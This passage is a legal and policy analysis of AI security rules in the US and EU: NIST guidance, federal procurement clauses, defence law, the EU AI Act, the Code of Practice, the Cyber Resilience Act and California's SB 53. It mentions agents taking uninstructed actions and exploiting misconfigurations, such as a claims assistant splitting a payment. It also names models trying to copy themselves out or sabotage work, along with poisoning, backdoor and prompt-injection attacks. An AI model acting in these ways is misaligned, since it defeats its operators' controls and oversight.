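All five are voluntary for private companies. The AI Risk Management Framework is the broadest and the least specific. It sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and treats security as one of several characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as fairness and privacy. It names familiar threats, including data poisoning and the theft of models through their interfaces, but leaves most countermeasures to other documents. An appendix describing the tasks people perform around an AI system is now the most important part for suppliers, because a federal contract clause relies on those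 descriptions.

The Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) is closer to everyday security work. It is a "community profile", NIST's term for a version of its Cybersecurity Framework that serves a group's shared interests. The profile adds AI-specific priorities and considerations to each outcome in the framework. Under governance, for example, a company would make sure that the relevant teams know which business outcomes depend on AI and can respond when it makes errors. The company could meet that outcome with anything from a one-hour briefing to a new department.

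Betancourt calls the profile voluntary for "most" organisations. The main exception is probably federal agencies, because a 2017 executive order required them to use the Cybersecurity Framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use the profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. That is plausible for a finished profile, but the December draft would be harder to use this way because a company could reply that NIST was still asking the public what the profile should contain.

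The October 2026 practices come from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to design their controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. However, they treat an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker.

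The claims assistant that split a £2,000 payment into four without being instructed to may therefore have caused a control incident. If it had been following hidden instructions in an invoice, the same four transfers would be a cyber security incident. The distinction is hard to apply until the cause is known.

The agencies also use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier guidance used "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to a recent executive order on the wording of official communications and non-statutory documents. Statutes keep the old term, so a contract that cites both statutes and the new guidance needs a definition that covers both terms.

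### One control, from the catalogue to an AI system

The control overlays are meant to be more exact than the profile. They adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many of these controls have blanks for the organisation to fill. An overlay can fill those blanks for a particular technology, add or remove controls, and explain how a control applies.

Control SI-7, for example, requires an organisation that applies it to use integrity verification tools to detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and to act when it finds any. The organisation specifies which items to check and what action to take. If a federal agency uses a model to score benefit claims for signs of fraud, but lists only its operating system and application code for checking, as it might for any other system, the tools won't detect an intruder's changes to the model's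 weights.

An AI overlay could list the model's weights, the fine-tuning data and the score that triggers an investigation in the first blank. The agency would record a cryptographic hash of each approved file and check the files against those hashes whenever the system loads the model. The overlay could fill the second blank with an instruction to reject any file that does not match and restore the last good copy.

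These entries are illustrative because NIST has not settled its own. NIST (2025) announced the project with a concept paper in August 2025. In a January discussion draft on predictive AI (models that score or forecast), NIST (2026) was still asking how detailed the overlays should be and which further controls to include. At the end of May, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed only one related publication, the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

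Even a well-written overlay for SI-7 would miss some attacks. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the agency approved it. If somebody poisoned the training data before approval, the agency has approved a poisoned model and every later hash check will pass. The overlay would therefore also need controls such as SR-4, which covers recording where components and data came from.

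### What federal agencies owe

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires the head of every federal agency to protect the agency's information and systems in proportion to the risk, including systems that a contractor runs on its behalf. FISMA has no separate rules for AI, but it applies to AI systems because they are information systems.

Mandatory federal standards require civilian agencies to use SP 800-53. An agency rates each system low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach could do, takes the matching set of controls and adjusts it. A senior official must accept the remaining risk before the system goes live. SI-7 is in the moderate and high sets, so an agency with a moderate-rated fraud model already has to check integrity, though no finished overlay specifies that it should check the weights.

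The overlay may not become compulsory when it is finished. NIST plans to put the January material into two interagency reports, which do not bind agencies by themselves. An agency could adopt the overlay, or the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could direct all agencies to use it. Unlike most laws that apply to companies, FISMA is enforced through inspectors general, who evaluate each agency's security every year, and through OMB's reports to Congress. A claimant whose file leaked could not normally sue under the act.

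OMB added AI-specific duties in two April 2025 memoranda. M-25-21, on use, covers "high-impact" AI, roughly systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards and stop using those that fall short. These are mostly safety duties, although monitoring may also reveal tampering. M-25-22, on purchasing, directs agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, such as a ban on using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. Both memoranda bind suppliers only through the terms of their contracts.

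The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies the same catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, to cloud services. It assesses each service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. By law, an agency deciding whether to authorise the service for its own use must presume that the assessment is adequate. This somewhat resembles the presumption of conformity in EU law, but FedRAMP is a condition of selling to the government, so the insurer's cloud company could ignore it if it served only private customers. An authorisation also gives an agency more information about the cloud service than about any model running on it, and running a poisoned model on an authorised service does not make the model safer.

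NIST guidance that begins as voluntary often becomes a procurement requirement. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) cites SP 800-53 and SP 800-161 on supply chains, which some procurements require, and says the draft guidance on AI data centres could become a requirement too. That draft divides responsibility between the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model owners, with most of it falling on the operator. If agencies adopt the draft, cloud companies will probably be affected first.

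### Defence contracts

Congress has told the Department of Defense to go further and write security requirements for AI itself. The instructions are in the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which was enacted on 18 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identifies the Act as Public Law 119-60.

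Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI cyber security for the department's own systems and a review of current practice. According to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner commentary, the findings were due in Congress by 31 August 2026. They were to cover gaps in protection, commercial tools that secure AI while it runs, and any extra powers or money the department needs. A contractor might supply information for the review but owes no new duty under it.

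Section 1513 directs the department to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must write the framework into its acquisition rules (DFARS) and its scheme for checking contractors' security, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The requirements would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

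AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classes the section as applying mainly to government. That describes the law today better than the law firm's headline, which says Congress is imposing requirements on contractors. The section instructs the Secretary of Defense, and a contractor cannot breach a framework before it is in the contract. The headline describes the instruction's eventual effect. AGORA also notes that the department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, so they may differ between contractors.

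No acquisition rule implementing section 1513 appears to be in force as of November 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that some provisions of the act have no effect until the acquisition rules change, which can take two to four years or more.

Freshfields, another law firm, expects AI to follow the same course as the department's existing cyber security clauses. Those clauses already require contractors that hold certain defence information to meet a NIST standard, SP 800-171, and throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted such terms without meeting them. The comparison works well for the legal mechanism but may understate the difficulty of complying. SP 800-171 mostly covers protecting information on ordinary computer systems, which the industry had practised for decades. Contractors required to secure a model against manipulation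 would have no proven defences against most attacks.

Later measures have not settled the matter. According to the Washington Examiner, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 aims to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence, so it mainly concerns defending with AI rather than securing AI systems. The defence act for fiscal year 2027 is unfinished. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also describes the negotiations as unfinished.

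### The civilian clause

Civilian procurement has moved faster. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause on language models on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is a "class deviation", an approved departure from GSA's acquisition regulation for a class of contracts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation after public comment.

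GSA's contracting officers put the clause in new solicitations and may add it to older contracts. A company has these duties only once its contract includes the clause, so not every supplier's duties start on 19 October. GSA planned to add the clause to its standing schedule contracts, through which many agencies buy, in a 6 November update, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

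According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which the language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause is not part of the contract if the contractor uses the model only for its own back-office work, or if the model is incidental to the product.

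MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists the main duties of a contractor within its scope:

- keep government data on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services, unless the contracting officer consents in writing to something else;
- separate it logically from other customers' data, and delete it securely when the contract ends;
- leave it out of model training unless the contract expressly allows that use;
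- report security incidents that may affect the data within 72 hours of discovery, with daily updates until they are resolved;
- give the government "commercially reasonable" means of human oversight, including a summary of the steps that an agent records.

Some of these duties are exact, but others, such as the oversight duty, are open to interpretation. Most protect the government's data rather than the model. A contractor could keep every file on an authorised server and still supply a chatbot vulnerable to prompt injection, although it would have to report an incident if an attack put government data at risk. Section 1513 could be more demanding because it addresses the security of the AI itself.

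The clause also uses a voluntary text to help determine which companies must accept contract terms. The contractor has to pass terms on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the AI. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause refers to Appendix A of the AI Risk Management Framework for the meaning of those tasks. NIST wrote the appendix to help organisations assign work.

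### A foreign supplier with no government customers

Suppose the British software firm behind the insurer's chatbot has never sold anything to the US government but licenses the chatbot to an American contractor. Whether American requirements apply to the firm depends mostly on how the contractor uses the chatbot.

An American contractor might buy an AI system from a British firm. If the contractor uses the system to answer its own employees' questions about holiday pay, the GSA clause does not apply. If the contractor supplies it to a federal agency as a help desk, and the public's questions pass through the British firm's servers, the firm is handling government data and counts as a subcontractor. The contractor must then write the relevant terms into its contract with the firm, and the firm owes those duties to the contractor. The firm has no contract with the agency, which would normally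 pursue the contractor if something went wrong.

The terms also apply further down the supply chain, because GSA counts a company that supplies a subcontractor as a subcontractor too if it handles government data in connection with the contract. The British firm may therefore need matching promises from the laboratory whose model processes the questions and from the cloud company that hosts the chatbot. Getting them could be the hardest part of the job, because a small software firm has little power to change a large laboratory's standard terms. The American contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and remains responsible for a model it does not control, so it has good reason to ask for evidence.

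In a third arrangement, the firm delivers a copy of its software to the contractor, which runs it on the contractor's own servers, and no government data reaches Britain. The firm now seems to fall outside the mandatory flow-down, but the earlier drafts would not have exempted it. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled, which would have ruled out the product. The June draft dropped the ban. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft imposed duties on developers and others throughout the supply chain, even those with no part in the main contract. An Nvidia executive argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause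 largely takes that approach.

A foreign firm is still at a disadvantage. Contractors must use systems developed and run in the US as much as they can, so an American rival may win the work. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with a foreign government's requirements. On a plain reading, that could include changes the firm made to satisfy the EU AI Act. The firm would not have to undo such changes, but it would need a record of which changes it made for which law.

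In defence work, the department's existing cyber security clauses can already flow down to the firm if the contractor passes it protected defence information. Section 1513 might also cover a firm that writes the software in London without seeing any defence data, because the test may be whether a company develops or hosts AI for the department. This will remain unclear until the department drafts the clause.

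The insurer uses the same chatbot but cannot enforce the terms the firm has accepted for the American contractor. It may still get some of the benefit, since the firm might find it cheaper to maintain one secure version than two. To rely on that benefit, the insurer needs similar terms in its own contract.

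## European Union law on AI systems, models and digital products

A company that sells AI in the EU has statutory security duties regardless of its contracts. The AI Act regulates AI systems in certain high-risk uses and, separately, the most capable general-purpose models. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates hardware and software products, whether or not they contain AI. Both regulations apply directly in all member states and can also bind companies based outside the EU.

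| Layer | Who owes the main duty | What it has to do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems (AI Act, Articles 15 and 26) | The provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | Build the system to an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | The provider of the model | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |
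| Products with digital elements (CRA) | The manufacturer | Design the product securely and fix its vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027, but 11 September 2026 for reporting |

### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A system is also high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. How attractive the system is to attackers doesn't affect its classification.

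The only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so the motor insurer's chatbot is very probably not high-risk, even though it can pay out money and a successful prompt injection could be expensive. The insurer's fraud filter is probably outside Annex III too. The entry on credit scoring makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, although DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that a bank's fraud detection might fall under Annex III along with its credit scoring.

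Suppose the insurer starts selling health cover in the EU and the software firm builds a model that sets each customer's premium. The model is high-risk, with the software firm as its provider and the insurer as its deployer.

Amendments in 2026 narrowed the class for products. A component still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. Otherwise it must have a safety function, which now means that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. DLA Piper contrasts an AI feature that saves energy in a factory with one that detects overheating and shuts the equipment down. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also limit how Article 15 applies to other products if the legislation on those products protects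 people at least as well.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires the system to maintain accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout its life. The Act doesn't define accuracy, but the provider has to declare the system's level of accuracy, and how it measured this, in the instructions for use. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans can help achieve it. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider also has to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs are fed back in as input.

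Cyber security under Article 15 means resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* page lists the AI-specific weaknesses that a provider has to address where appropriate:

- Data poisoning: somebody alters old claims records so that the premium model learns to underprice a disease.
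- Model poisoning: the software firm builds on a ready-made component that already contains a backdoor.
- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: an applicant words a medical history so that the model misreads it.
- Confidentiality attacks: an outsider works out from the model's answers whose records trained it.
- Model flaws: weaknesses in the model itself, a category loose enough to take in most of what the others miss.

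For each of these, the provider needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but an injected instruction fits the wording on inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" fairly well. The general duty would cover it anyway, because the list only gives what the measures must include.

The distinction between robustness and cyber security depends on whether there is an attacker, much like the distinction between safety and security. Article 15 covers both robustness and cyber security, so when a high-risk system misbehaves, the provider can decide whether it had a duty without first establishing the cause.

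Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), read the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demands for resilience against disruptions to performance. These can come through the model, its inputs or its training data, with or without an adversary. A model that sets insurance premiums might misprice customers because people in a new market differ from those in the training data, or because somebody tampered with the records. The wrong prices could look much the same, but tests of how the model handles a new market do little to rule out tampering.

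The article does not set an exact level of protection. Technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the wording on robustness ("as resilient as possible") sounds stricter but is no easier to measure. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics, but the paragraph doesn't name cyber security, which is arguably where companies most need a measure.

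### What deployers owe

Article 26 does not explicitly require a deployer to secure a high-risk system. Under the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page, the insurer must use the premium model according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The insurer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents.

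Most of the deployer's security duties therefore depend on the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions the level of cyber security it tested for and the circumstances that could reduce it. If the software firm's instructions restrict who may upload medical records, and the insurer lets every call-centre worker do it, the insurer has probably breached Article 26. But if the instructions contain little about security, the insurer has few security duties under Article 26. It is in the insurer's interest to read the instructions before it buys the software, and to ask for better ones if they lack detail.

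If EU financial services law already regulates the internal governance of a financial institution that deploys an AI system, the institution meets the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, and it keeps its logs with its other regulatory records. The paragraph that grants this relief also deals with suspending a system and reporting incidents, but the relief refers to "the monitoring obligation", so an insurer can't safely assume that it extends to those other duties.

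### Agreements with suppliers

If the software firm builds the premium model on the laboratory's model, it can't secure the premium model alone. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among the things supplied. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model.

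This puts a small firm in a better position than in the American supply chain, where it needed the laboratory's promises but no law required the laboratory to make any. EU law requires both of them to have an agreement, and since the 2026 amendments a breach can lead to a fine. They still have to negotiate the details, and DLA Piper recommends covering model updates, testing, audit rights and cyber security.

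The insurer could accidentally become a provider if it used the motor claims chatbot to set health premiums. That would change the system's purpose to a high-risk one, and the provider's duties, including those in Article 15, would pass to the insurer. The software firm would have to cooperate by handing over technical documentation, explaining known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its chatbot was not to become a high-risk system. Such a clause is easy to add to a licence, so the insurer should check for one before trying new uses.

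### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Article 15 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The same dates apply to Article 26. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later, less than a week before the original start date.

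The European Parliament and Council cite late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have tied the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest start dates. The adopted text has only the fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again, unless the legislature intervenes a second time.

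Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If the software firm launches the premium model in November 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems won't apply to it until its design changes significantly. For products sold in many copies, the launch date of the first copy counts for all copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

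This rule suits products that rarely change, such as lifts, better than software that changes every fortnight. It also gives a provider a reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even though the system may need a redesign to withstand a new attack. A routine security patch is unlikely to count as a significant change, but moving the premium model onto a different underlying model might well count, even if the new one were safer.

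### The most capable models

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of AI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

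The article does not list attacks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* comes closest, mentioning accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, unauthorised access and the circumvention of safety measures. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, with controls on both physical and digital access. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

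The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more specific. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Under the commitment on security, a signatory first sets a security goal, which names the kinds of attacker it means to withstand. These have to include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. It then takes measures that meet the goal. An appendix lists what these should achieve:

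- Ordinary security: keep intruders off the network, resist phishing and malware, and patch vulnerabilities.
- Protection of unreleased weights: keep a register of every place that holds a copy, encrypt the copies, and prevent anyone from moving them to unmanaged devices.
- Restricted interfaces: allow only the people and software that need the weights to reach them, and review the code through which they do so.
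- Insider threats: screen staff who could reach the weights, and guard against a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage the work.
- Assurance: test the defences, bring in outside reviewers where the company's own expertise falls short, and monitor for intrusions.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. It also stops applying to a model once the company publishes the weights.

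The code treats resistance to jailbreaks mainly as a safety measure, in a commitment separate from the one on security, whereas the recital includes the circumvention of safety measures under cyber security. This makes little difference to signatories, because they have accepted both commitments.

### What signing the code changes

A company that doesn't sign the code still owes the duty in Article 55, but signing affects how it demonstrates compliance. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on the code to do so. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission says that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that ignores the code loses that advantage, and the Commission can enforce Article 55 against it.

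The Parliament and Council state in a recital to the 2026 amendments that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, even to signatories that follow them. They also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It had found this code adequate in August 2025.

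The Commission's list of signatories, published that month, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that in its view went beyond the Act. Several smaller companies also signed, but the Safety and Security chapter will have no practical effect on those whose models never reach the systemic-risk class.

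A provider that doesn't sign the code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice it has to write its own account of which attackers it defends against and how, and persuade the Commission that this is enough. The guidelines suggest comparing the provider's measures with those in the code, and say that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The code is therefore likely to shape the assessment even of companies that rejected it. If the laboratory has not signed, the insurer can't conclude that the laboratory's weights are badly protected, but it has one fewer document to judge their protection by.

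### Products with digital elements

The CRA requires manufacturers to build security into any hardware or software product whose expected use includes a connection to a device or network. It excludes some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must also limit unauthorised access, protect the data it handles and have few points open to attack.

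After the sale, the manufacturer must also list the product's software components, test it regularly, accept vulnerability reports and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. These fairly ordinary requirements suit an AI product to the extent that it is ordinary software.

Whether the CRA applies to software depends on how the supplier delivers it. A "product with digital elements" is a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions". These are remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A standalone online service is not part of such a product. The CRA's recitals leave these services, including software that customers rent over the internet, to the EU's general law on network security.

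For the insurer's chatbot this gives three results:

- If the software firm runs the chatbot on its own servers and customers open it in a browser, it is a service and usually outside the CRA.
- If the firm delivers software for the insurer to install, it has sold a product, and the firm is the manufacturer.
- If the insurer offers the chatbot in a phone app under its own name, the app is a product and the insurer is the manufacturer, even if it charges nothing for the app and another company wrote it.

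In the third case, the CRA probably also covers the servers behind the app, if the firm built them for the insurer and the app needs them. The laboratory's model is harder to place, but it seems to fall outside the CRA because the laboratory designed it for general use and not under the insurer's responsibility. The insurer would still have to check that a component it relies on does not weaken the app's security.

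The boundary is a little odd from a security point of view, because where a chatbot runs matters little to an attacker who can talk to it. It makes more sense as product law, because a buyer who installs software depends on the manufacturer for updates for years, while the operator of a service can repair its own copy overnight.

### How a standard becomes a presumption

A provider can comply with Article 15 without using any standard. A harmonised standard makes compliance easier to prove, through a sequence in which each step depends on the one before:

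1. The Commission asks a European standards body for a standard that supports a particular requirement.
2. The body's committees draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.
4. A provider applies the standard, or part of it, to its system and records how.
5. The provider carries out the conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III it assesses itself, and it then signs a declaration that the system meets the Act.
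6. If an authority later examines the system, it has to start from the assumption that the system meets the requirements that the standard covers. The authority can still show that it does not.

Article 40 limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). The draft cyber security standard leaves out conventional security, so the software firm's presumption might cover data poisoning but not an intruder who logs in with an administrator's stolen password.

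The first harmonised standard under the AI Act dates from October 2026 and covers quality management. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing and data management, and a provider could now use the standard to show that it has them. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15, because a company can follow good procedures and still produce a model that leaks medical records.

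The cyber security standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. If CEN and CENELEC keep to their forecast of January 2027, less than eleven months will remain for the Commission to review it and for providers to apply it before Article 15 takes effect.

Other routes lead to the same requirement:

| Route | Legal effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity | None for cyber security yet |
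| Common specification written by the Commission | Presumption of conformity | Only a fallback for missing or unsatisfactory standards |
| Certificate under an EU cyber security scheme | Presumption of conformity | Only as far as the certificate covers the requirement |
| Declaration under the CRA | The system counts as compliant | Only for products, and on conditions |
| The provider's own evidence | No presumption | The authority may disagree |

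Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as published on Springlex, the Commission may write common specifications when, for example, no standards body has accepted its request for a standard or a standard has missed its deadline. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, a certified system must still meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act counts towards Article 15

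A premium model that the insurer installs on its own servers is both a high-risk AI system and a product under the CRA. Without a rule to connect the two laws, the software firm would have to prove the model's cyber security twice. Article 12 of the CRA supplies the rule, and Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* reproduces it. The model counts as meeting the cyber security requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies three conditions:

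- the product itself meets the CRA's essential requirements;
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too;
- the declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The last condition limits how much work the rule can save. The manufacturer has to show Article 15's level of protection in the declaration, so it has to know what that level is. A secure login page and regular updates aren't enough on their own. Recitals to both laws direct manufacturers to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks when they assess the risks. The rule therefore mainly saves the software firm a second set of paperwork. The firm still has to consider attacks on AI and meet the duties on accuracy and robustness.

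The 2026 amendments copied this rule from the CRA into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The Parliament and Council explain that they wanted to make the existing rule more visible and that the relationship between the two laws "should not be affected", although DLA Piper calls it "a new interaction".

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* dates the new paragraph from 2 August 2026, well before Article 15 applies. Article 15 starts for Annex III uses on 2 December 2027, nine days before the CRA's main requirements. A provider that launches a high-risk product during those nine days probably can't yet issue the declaration it needs for the shortcut. Few providers will be affected, and those that are can prove compliance in another way or wait.

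The rule also doesn't cover online services. If the software firm hosts the premium model and the insurer uses it through a browser, the model is still high-risk but is no longer a product under the CRA. The firm then has to show compliance with Article 15 in another way, even though the model and its weaknesses are the same.

The two laws also have different assessment procedures. A system that falls under both normally follows the AI Act's procedure. But if the CRA classes a product as important or critical, and the AI Act would let the provider carry out its own assessment, the CRA's procedure governs the cyber security part. That may mean paying an outside body. Under Recital 78 to the AI Act, the AI Act's self-assessment still applies to everything else.

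### Does the law bind before anyone can say what compliance is?

One objection to these rules is that the EU holds companies to a standard of security that nobody has defined. The Parliament and Council partly conceded this in their reasons for the 2026 amendments, writing that the delay in preparing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For high-risk systems, they responded by postponing the date on which the requirements apply, so Article 15 does not yet bind anyone.

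It could return in December 2027, because the new dates do not depend on the standards. A missing standard would not by itself make Article 15 meaningless, because courts regularly apply vague rules and some failures would breach the article on any reading. The lack of a standard would be a weak defence for a provider that never checked where its training data came from, or that left the premium model's weights on an open server.

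The difficulty is knowing when a careful provider has done enough. For the premium model, that means deciding how many evasion attempts it should withstand, and from how skilled an attacker. A standard can specify the tests, the records and perhaps a pass mark, but it can't supply a proven defence where research hasn't found one. Drawing on machine learning research, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and they hope to inform the standards. But some of the uncertainty comes from the technology and would remain even if a well-drafted standard were published on time.

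Late standards can also cost money directly, as they can under the CRA. Makers of some other regulated products may likewise assess their own compliance if they have applied harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the maker has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those standards or specifications cover cyber security, a manufacturer that would have assessed itself has to pay for an outside assessment.

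The objection looks stronger against Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and requires an "adequate" level of protection, still without a harmonised standard. The code appeared only about three weeks before the duty began. But the Commission could not enforce the duty for another year, the companies concerned are few and mostly large, and the code explains in some detail what they should do. Those that declined to sign it accepted some uncertainty they could have avoided. The objection barely applies to the CRA's reporting duties, because a manufacturer doesn't need a technical standard to report a vulnerability that someone is exploiting.

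So companies can find out what kind of work the law requires before it binds them, but often not how much will be enough. This is a bigger problem for the software firm than for the laboratory, because the firm has fewer lawyers and less money for tests that may turn out to be the wrong ones. It can reasonably start with the threat analysis, data records and supplier agreements, which it will need however it chooses to comply, and wait for the final text of prEN 18282 before paying for an elaborate test programme.

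## US state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish their own practices and penalise those that don't follow them. Unlike the EU, these states don't set a level of security that developers must reach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first, and the other two states copied most of its text.

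Under consumer law, a laboratory could comply simply by withdrawing a false security pledge. SB 53 closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish commitments and follow them.

### Who has to publish

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that threshold, 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can fall under Article 55 of the AI Act but outside SB 53.

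The main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenues, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must provide a short transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages, but it need not mention security. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore hold valuable model weights without having to publish how it protects them. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", but the revenue threshold also exempts low-revenue companies at the frontier from the main duties.

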